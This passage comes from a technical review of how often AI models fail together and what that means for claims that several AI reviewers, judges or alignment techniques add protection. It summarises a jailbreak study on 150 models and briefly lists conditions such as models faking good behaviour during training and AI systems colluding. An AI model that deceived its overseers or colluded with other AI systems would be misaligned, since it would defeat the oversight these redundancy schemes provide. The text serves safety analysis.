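Bommasani and colleagues also tested models built on a common base model, with mixed results. They trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting either from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, or from random parameters. The models that started from random parameters failed together most, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that these models, trained only on the celebrity photographs, all learned that collection's quirks, while CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid this.

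For text, the models that kept their common base unchanged and trained only a final layer failed together most often. But a method that changed only 0.08% of the base's parameters produced about as many joint failures as one that changed all of them. The number of parameters two models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together.

### Failures that come from the sample and failures that come from the run

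Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why several models trained on one dataset might all get an input wrong. The sample may be unrepresentative, so that nearly every model trained on it fails on that input. Or the sample may be adequate, but each training run has its own chance of getting the input wrong.

For a given input, let g be the probability that a model trained on a particular sample of data fails on that input. The value of g varies from sample to sample, with an average of q. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies again, with samples of training data taking the place of inputs. Two models trained on separate samples both fail with probability q². Training them on the same sample raises that probability by the variance of g, to q² + Var(g).

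Suppose q is 10%. At one extreme, a tenth of samples cause every run to fail and the rest cause no failures. Two models trained on the same sample then both fail 10% of the time, and using separate samples reduces this to 1%. At the other extreme, each sample causes a tenth of its runs to fail. Two models then both fail 1% of the time whether or not they share data, so a second run on the same data reduces joint failures as much as training on a second corpus.

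Missing data belongs to the first extreme. If 1 record in 1,000 concerns some small group of people, a sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none about that group, and every model trained on such a sample may fail for them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases, whatever the learning method, the amount of data has to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the joint failure rate on such an input down to γ. Their proofs cover models that sort inputs into two classes, which is much simpler than writing text, but the two sources of failure also exist in language models.

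### 150 models from 25 data recipes

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind with language models. The researchers wanted to know whether two models trained on the same data would fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.

Chang and colleagues avoided most of the cost by starting from DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters. It contains three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, all with the same design and 100 billion training tokens. They gave all 75 models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 prompts 20 times, and a classifier marked which answers were refusals. Answers that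 didn't refuse counted as failures.

Each model thus has a failure rate for every prompt. To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their rates across all the prompts. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even identical models below a correlation of 1, so they divided each correlation by an estimate of how consistently the models' own answers agreed. The corrected averages were:

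| What the two models have in common | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The same data recipe, in separate runs | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues conclude that which prompts a model fails on depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data.

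The pattern is similar for prompts that a model fails most reliably. When one model failed a prompt at least nine times out of ten, another model from the same pretraining run also failed it that often in 75% of cases. The figure was 61% for a model from a separate run of the same recipe and 59% for a model from a different recipe.

The data had a larger influence on how often models failed. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe.

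Both findings affect how often two models fail together. If two models' failure rates across prompts have means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and a correlation of r, the co-failure rate is m₁m₂ + r·s₁s₂. The table below assumes that the original model fails 28% of the time, close to Chang and colleagues' estimate after they corrected for the classifier's mistakes, and that both standard deviations are 30 points, which is a guess. It also assumes that a safer recipe lowers the failure rate by 3.5 points, the standard deviation they measured between recipes before that correction.

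| Second model | Correlation | Its failure rate | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 28% | 16.7% |
| Same recipe, new run | 0.811 | 28% | 15.1% |
| Different recipe, equally safe | 0.779 | 28% | 14.9% |
| Different recipe, safer | 0.779 | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| Independent failures | 0 | 28% | 7.8% |

Choosing a different recipe reduces joint failures mainly if that recipe is safer. With every option, joint failures remain far more common than they would be if the models failed independently.

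Chang and colleagues checked several ways the difference between runs might be an artefact. Two of them labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each answer. By these labels, models from the same run still agreed more than models from separate runs. The gap was 0.156 before any noise correction, compared with 0.203 by the classifier's labels on the same answers. The interval around the gap from the human labels is wide (0.036 to 0.294) but excludes zero. The classifier missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%.

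They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. In short test runs of the same kind, most of the parameter tables already differed after the first training step, because GPUs don't perform calculations identically each time. The repeated models correlated at 0.844 with the original and with each other, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds with that recipe. Sharing just the starting parameters, or just the order of the data, made no detectable difference. Using the same seed for the versions with and without S would therefore do very little to cancel out chance at this size.

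Single runs were also unreliable for comparing recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe. As an estimate for its recipe, one model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.4 points, and averaging three runs reduced this to 2.0. With three runs per recipe, the difference between two recipes would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a difference of less than about 5.6 points could easily be chance.

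### What the correlation of 0.779 includes

The 0.779 agreement is between models that still share data. Every model in the study had the same post-training data, size and design. The recipes differ in source, filtering and deduplication, but those that start from the same source presumably keep many of the same pages, and web collections in general overlap. Estimating the effect of S would require a comparison in which both models lack the common text, and the study has none.

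Prompt difficulty also makes models fail together, because any model is more likely to miss a heavily disguised request than a blunt one. Chang and colleagues estimated part of this effect using 1,212 prompts built from a limited set of recurring parts. For each model, they calculated how much each part raised or lowered the failure rate and subtracted it. The gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a corrected correlation can hardly exceed 1, models from separate runs of one recipe can't have correlated much above 0.475 after this subtraction. Much of the original agreement therefore came from parts that were hard, or easy, for all the models.

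Even that doesn't establish the role of data, because the models used to estimate difficulty may have learned from the same text. Testing models with no pretraining or post-training data in common would help.

The shared post-training data needs a similar test. The researchers replaced the safety examples for one recipe, and the difference between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe hardly changed (0.178 against 0.175). This was a sensible check on their main claim, but in each case it compared models that had learned refusal from the same examples, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.779 comes from all 150 models having the same examples. To measure that, an analyst would post-train one pretraining run on each set of examples and compare the results, then do the same with runs from different recipes.

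The small drop from 0.811 to 0.779 has to be read in the same way. It is the benefit of replacing one recipe with another from this collection while everything else the models share stays the same. If the 25 recipes were more alike than the corpora of two rival companies, the benefit of a truly different corpus would be larger. The recipe does affect which failures a model makes. The researchers identified a model's recipe from its pattern of failures in 24 of 50 cases, using models from other runs of each recipe for reference, whereas guessing would have succeeded in two.

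### Reconciling the two experiments

Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data usually raises joint failures. Chang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, although their study will often be cited for finding that data hardly matters. In both studies, models with the same data failed together somewhat more than models with different data, and in Chang and colleagues' study the interval for the difference (0.024 to 0.043) excludes zero.

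The experiments differ most in where the variation between models comes from. Logistic regression gives almost the same model every time it is trained on the same few hundred records, so nearly all the variation comes from which records are in the sample, and Cohen and colleagues' formula predicts a large effect from sharing them. With a corpus of 100 billion tokens, chance in sampling should matter little for common topics, while training a network with a billion parameters involves much more randomness. The formula then predicts a small effect from sharing data, because retraining on the same data already produces most of the available variation. Bommasani and colleagues saw the beginning of this when their gap closed with larger samples.

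Bommasani and colleagues replaced records with others of the same kind, and Chang and colleagues replaced whole recipes. Neither compared models that had a kind of data with models that lacked it, so material that only some corpora contain, including errors, could still have a large effect. Failures to refuse may also be a poor guide to factual errors, which depend more directly on particular text.

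### Removing a whole topic

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be when the training data lacks a subject entirely. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus with and without documents about sensitive areas of biology. They wanted to keep openly released models from learning information that someone could misuse. They tested what the models knew with harmless questions about related material.

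The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Training went slightly beyond one pass through the remaining data to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and only about 5% were removed. Approved documents on similar subjects replaced them, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. An analyst of shared data would also want this kind of replacement.

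The filtered models did much worse on the target questions, but no loss of unrelated abilities was observed. They also resisted relearning the information during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

Filtering worked here partly because O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Rosser and Lee changed only the fine-tuning data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed the whole subject from pretraining, which left the model few copies of the material to learn from. Because they removed so much at once, nobody can tell which of the documents mattered.

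They tested the models individually, but a simple example shows how filtering could affect joint failure. Suppose filtering raises the failure rate on these questions from 50% to 75%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options, and the models are otherwise independent. Two unfiltered models would both fail on 25% of the questions, a filtered and an unfiltered model on 37.5%, and two filtered models on 56.25%. The interaction is 6.25 points, the square of the 25-point effect. Two developers who used the same filter would create a shared gap in their models' knowledge, even if the training data otherwise had little in common.

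A real test would need at least two runs on the filtered corpus and two on the unfiltered one, so that no model is paired with itself. At the speed that Madaan and colleagues reported, training a model of this size on 550 billion tokens would take about 40,000 A100-hours, so four runs would take about 160,000. O'Brien and colleagues have released their data and models, which would reduce the compute needed to extend the experiment.

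### From small models to large ones

Researchers can afford to repeat training only for models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Whether the results apply to larger models depends on how the variation between runs changes with size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, using the PolyPythias models. For each size, they compared the probabilities that five models with different seeds assigned to the next piece of text.

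Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They diverged as they started to use context, then slowly converged again after about 2,000 steps. Larger models converged faster in this last stage, and the smallest hardly converged at all. If the trend continues, two large models trained on the same data will be more alike than two small ones. A new run on the same data would produce less variety than it did in Chang and colleagues' study, and the choice of corpus would matter relatively more.

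There is little evidence that the trend extends to larger models. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, and the test text contained only 4,662 tokens. Chang and colleagues' results fit the trend loosely. For their main recipe, the correlation between separate runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. Goel and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar errors is also consistent with the trend, though they compared models from different developers.

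Runs also converged unevenly, agreeing closely on frequent words and on words such as "the" and "of", but much less on rare words and on nouns and verbs. On infrequent words, the models ended training less alike than they began. A drug name and its dose rarely appear in training text, so small models trained on the same page may well differ in whether they learn the error on it. A larger model is more likely to learn the error in every run, so the failure would depend on the data rather than the run.

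The results may also not apply to commercial models, because Chang and colleagues stopped before the reinforcement learning stages of the recipe they followed. Commercial developers use a good deal of reinforcement learning, which could make their models more or less alike.

Small models are better suited to testing whether an effect exists than to estimating its size. If planted errors in a shared source make two small models fail together, the mechanism exists. If they don't, the models may have been too small to learn the errors, which the analyst can check by asking each model about them separately. Repeating the experiment at 150 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters would show whether the interaction grows, shrinks or changes sign with model size. The two smaller sizes together would cost less than a tenth as much as the largest, so it makes sense to run them first and use how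 much their results vary to decide how many large runs to do.

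## What each kind of evidence permits in a redundancy claim

Few operators can retrain a model, so most choose among finished ones and have to decide how much protection a second or third adds. A redundancy claim puts a number on that protection, for example that at most 1% of serious bugs get past all the models reviewing the code. The lowest number an operator can honestly claim depends on how often the models miss the same bugs.

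### Three reviewers that each miss 5% of faults

Suppose an operator has three models review every software change, and any one of them can block it. Each misses 5% of faults, so a fault reaches users only when all three miss it. If the misses were independent, 0.05³ = 0.0125% of faults would reach users, or one in 8,000. With a beta factor of 0.3, shared causes let through 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% of faults, and independent misses that coincide add 0.004%. In total, about one fault in 67 reaches users, 120 times as many as if all misses were independent.

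| Beta factor | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss | Improvement of three over one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 0.0125% | 400 times |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 0.26% | 19 times |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% | 9.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.62% | 1.50% | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% | 2.0 times |
| 1 (full dependence) | 5% | 5% | none |

Once β reaches about 0.05, the improvement from using three reviewers instead of one is close to 1/β. Raising β from 0 to 0.05 multiplies the escapes by 21, and raising it from 0.05 to 1 multiplies them by another 19. So an operator who can't tell a β of 0 from a β of 0.05 doesn't know whether three reviewers are 400 times better than one or 19 times better.

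Nobody has failure records for language models like those nuclear engineers use to estimate beta, and the available figures disagree. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They assume that 90% of an auditor's misses are shared if it belongs to the same model family as the system it audits, and that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds. They calculate that a conventional internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They state that both inputs are declared, not measured, so the 5.9% is only an illustration.

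Measured values come from panels of models that judge other models' work. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, beta equals the correlation between two models' errors, divided by 1 − q, where q is the probability that a model errs for reasons of its own. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. If each judge is wrong on about a quarter of items, beta is 0.46. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online shopping, reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the betas would be at least 0.53 and 0.34. Betas of 0.34, 0.46 and 0.90 would let 1.7%, 2.3% and 4.5% of faults past the three reviewers.

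None of these values transfers safely to code review. The judges did a different job and may have been wrong far more often than 5% of the time, and the shared portion of a model's errors could rise or fall as errors become rarer. A single beta doesn't describe the nine judges well either. A value of 0.46 predicts that all nine would be wrong on more than 11% of items, but they were all wrong on only 5.1%. Chen found the opposite discrepancy, with more unanimous failures than a model fitted to pairs predicted. Chen also uses β for the rate at which every model is wrong, which was 0.052. Anyone who mistook that rate for a beta factor would credit the three reviewers with a 19-fold improvement without evidence.

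### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| The models come from different vendors | They may fail differently, so a test of the pair is worth running | Any particular beta factor |
| Measured co-failure | On inputs like those tested, with these model versions and this set-up, all the models miss at most a stated share of faults | The same rate on other inputs or after an update, or that shared data is the cause |
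| Low corpus overlap | The models are less likely to have learned an error from the same documents | That their failures are independent |
| Attribution | These documents are plausible sources of these shared errors | That removing them would end the shared errors, or by how much co-failure would fall |
| Retraining | In models of this size and recipe, changing this data changes co-failure by a measured amount | The same amount for a larger commercial model, or for a different body of data |

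A difference in vendor is weak evidence for a redundancy claim, partly because models from different vendors can still share so much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that two models can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure, surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard the work is checked against. Switching vendors changes only the training procedure and part of the model lineage. In the vendor-swap experiment, changing both the model and the vendor made no reliable difference beyond changing the model alone.

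Low overlap in training data is easier to overrate, because it can be mistaken for a direct measurement of independence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small image networks on either the same examples or two sets with none in common. Separate examples lowered the correlation between the networks' errors from 0.71 to 0.58 for handwritten letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for small colour photographs. Changing the network's design or starting values made almost no difference. If two of the code reviewers had correlations like those for letters, they would both miss 3.6% of faults after training on the same data and 3.0% after training on separate data. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 0.25%. The separate examples came from one collection, so corpora of different kinds might lower the correlation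 further. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

### Claims from measured co-failure alone

An operator can measure how many faults get past three reviewers without knowing why the reviewers miss them. The operator can plant 1,000 known faults, run all three reviewers on each, and count those that all three miss. If 15 escape, the 95% confidence interval for the escape rate runs from about 0.8% to 2.5%. The operator can then claim that, for faults like these, no more than about 2.5% get past all three. This claim holds whether the cause is shared data, hard faults or a badly written prompt.

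Supporting the 0.0125% figure in the same way would take about 24,000 planted faults, with none escaping. Multiplying the reviewers' miss rates instead would require showing that their errors are nearly uncorrelated, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For two reviewers that each miss 5% of faults, the Gottschalk formula requires roughly 1,500 faults to show that the correlation is below 0.05. Testing the pair directly to show a joint miss rate of 0.25% takes about 1,200.

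Operators have often tested the models only separately or in pairs. Many researchers then report a number of "effective votes", which for n models with an average error correlation of ρ is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. By this measure, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and *SynthAVE*'s 21 to about 2.6. The number is useful for judging how far to trust an average of the votes but, like other pairwise measures, it doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. If three reviewers each miss 5% of faults and their errors have pairwise correlations of 0.39, each pair misses 2.1% of faults together, but all three together could miss anywhere from none to 2.1%.

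Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this range into a procedure. If the whole system has run on the same inputs, they count its failures and use an exact confidence interval. If only parts of it have run together, they search every pattern of joint failure consistent with the measurements and report the worst case. In one four-stage pipeline, the guaranteed success rate rose from 25% to 41% when they measured joint success for groups of three stages as well as for pairs. They refuse to certify anything from a fitted dependence formula, because if the formula is wrong, more data narrows the interval around the wrong answer with no warning to the operator.

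A claim about "inputs like those tested" applies only if the mix of fault types is also similar. Suppose 90% of planted faults are ordinary and 0.5% of those escape all three reviewers, while the other 10% are timing errors between processes and 10.5% of those escape. The overall escape rate is 1.5%. On a project where 40% of faults are timing errors, it would rise to 4.5%, although no model has changed. Reporting the escape rate for each type of fault lets an operator recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, but not for one that includes an untested type.

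In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) account for the mix of inputs in their estimate. They tested three models that read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list a substance's official hazard codes, with a majority vote on each code. On substances with two or more codes, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed once in 70 runs, so it clearly protected against the weakest model's failures but wasn't clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. A redundancy claim should therefore compare the group with its best member, since the operator would otherwise use that model. The evidence is thin because the study covered only nine substances, with ten runs each.

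They also varied the quantities they didn't know. Raising beta, the share of the strongest model's failures that had a common cause, from 0 to 1 increased the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because the strongest model rarely failed. Letting the vote-counting software fail on 10% of requests raised the upper estimate to 15.5%. An operator should run this kind of calculation before paying to estimate beta, since another quantity may matter more.

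### When the operator needs to know the cause

Attribution becomes necessary when a claim must cover cases outside the test. If three models that review medical text all miss the same six wrong doses, the count alone doesn't show how they would do on the thousands of drugs the test left out. If tracing suggests that all six errors came from an outdated formulary, an analyst can predict errors on every other drug whose dose has changed since that edition. The analyst can then check the prediction by testing the models on some of those drugs, without retraining them.

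Choosing a more independent model sometimes requires attribution too. An operator comparing existing models can test each one alongside the current reviewer and buy the one that misses the fewest of the same faults, but this works only for faults the operator can plant. A buyer who worries about kinds of fault that haven't occurred yet needs attribution, and so does a developer building a second model to check the first, who has to know which data to change.

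Attribution also helps to fix the cause, because it shows a developer which documents to correct or replace. The operator still has to repeat the co-failure test, in case the tracing missed some copies of the error. Some faults have a simpler remedy that needs no attribution. For example, a short program that compares every dose with a register of approved medicines is not trained on web text, so it does not inherit errors from it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends such deterministic checks wherever they exist, but notes that each one detects only the faults it was written to detect.

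### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers also rely on redundancy when they combine several techniques for making one model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which conditions would defeat more than one of them. They compared seven techniques:

- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.
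- RLAIF replaces those judgments with another model's.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results.

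Their table marks each technique as exposed to a condition, not exposed, or unclear.

| Condition | Techniques exposed to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
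| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, the three cheapest to use, share five conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this mostly to the standard sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning that all three rely on. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so they are the more promising pair if developers can combine them.

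If one safeguard fails 5% of the time, adding a second that also fails 5% of the time, with a beta of 0.5, leaves a 2.6% chance that both fail. Instead adding an independent one that fails 20% of the time leaves a 1% chance. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often.

Their entries are judgments based on the literature, and they call the analysis exploratory. Knowing that techniques share a failure condition doesn't tell us how often the condition occurs or how likely each technique is to fail under it, so we can't get a beta factor from the table. The entries are also debatable. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but the accompanying discussion says it may be prone to both. If the discussion is right, that technique is exposed to four conditions instead of two.

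### Different models misled by one faulty source

Reviewers can also fail together because they rely on the same wrong information. Deleting a copy of a database is safe only if nobody is using the copy. If the monitoring service wrongly reports no activity, three models that consult it may all approve the deletion, even if their training was very different.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated votes of this kind, in which two approvals out of three were enough to go ahead. When one source was faulty, the rate of unsafe approvals was:

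| Reviewers | Sources | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three times | One shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | One shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three times | Three separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three different models | Three separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The reviewers were programs, not language models, and a faulty source misled each one with a fixed probability, so the result follows from the settings. For example, if a false reading misleads each reviewer 94% of the time, at least two of three will be misled 99% of the time. Real models might notice that something was wrong. He and Yu have written 120 tasks to test this, but they report no results from real models. The simulation also left out faults common to a model family, so the identical bottom rows don't show that using different models is pointless.

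The simulation does show that an analysis limited to training data can miss the dominant common cause. Two corpora could have no page in common, and retraining could show no interaction, yet one bad reading from a shared source would still lead to a wrong vote. He and Yu suggest counting the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to decide a vote. When every reviewer relies on the same source, that number is one, and adding reviewers without changing the number of approvals required can't raise it. Separate sources also helped in the simulation because reviewers disagreed in about 91% of the faulty cases, compared with 26% when they shared a source, and an operator can treat disagreement as an alarm.

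### Whether to assume full dependence by default

Nobody can look up beta, so an operator without measurements has to assume a starting value, and several proposals choose one near the pessimistic end. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) treats the correlation as potentially high whenever reviewers share a model family, a prompt template or a document collection, unless test data justify a lower figure. He and Yu count any unknown dependency as shared, and Ghanem and Al-Bander follow the rule that "unknown is not independent".

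The main argument for this is that one possible mistake is much larger than the other. If the true beta for the three code reviewers is 0.3, assuming full dependence overstates the escape rate by a factor of 3.3, while assuming independence understates it by a factor of 120. Superficial variety is also a poor reason to relax the assumption of full dependence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors, and that ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones. In samples of 100 comparisons, treating every judge's vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant result in 79% of cases, compared with 52% when each comparison was counted once.

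The case against assuming full dependence is that the assumption is usually false, and acting on it would throw away real protection. *SynthAVE*'s panel was worth fewer than three independent votes but outperformed every judge in it, and Ron and colleagues found that voting removed two thirds of failures. Assuming full dependence also gives three copies of one model the same credit as three carefully chosen reviewers, so an operator has no reason to choose the better arrangement or to measure it.

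Whether full dependence is the worst case depends on how many reviewers must catch a fault to block it. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5% of faults. If any one of them can block a fault, full dependence is the worst case, because the faults that all three miss can't outnumber those that any one misses. If a fault gets through whenever two of the three miss it, full dependence lets through 5% of faults. But if each pair of reviewers misses a different 2.5%, each reviewer still misses 5% and 7.5% of faults get through.

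The two sides are easier to reconcile if the operator separates the decision to install a second model from the claim made about it. The model is often worth installing before anyone has measured its independence, since it may catch something. But the operator should claim no benefit from it until a test supports one, and then only as much as the pessimistic end of the confidence interval allows. In the test with 1,000 planted faults, that means claiming a joint miss rate of 2.5% rather than the observed 1.5%. When a vendor replaces one of the three models, the operator should instead claim the rate at which the two unchanged models missed faults together, which the same test recorded.
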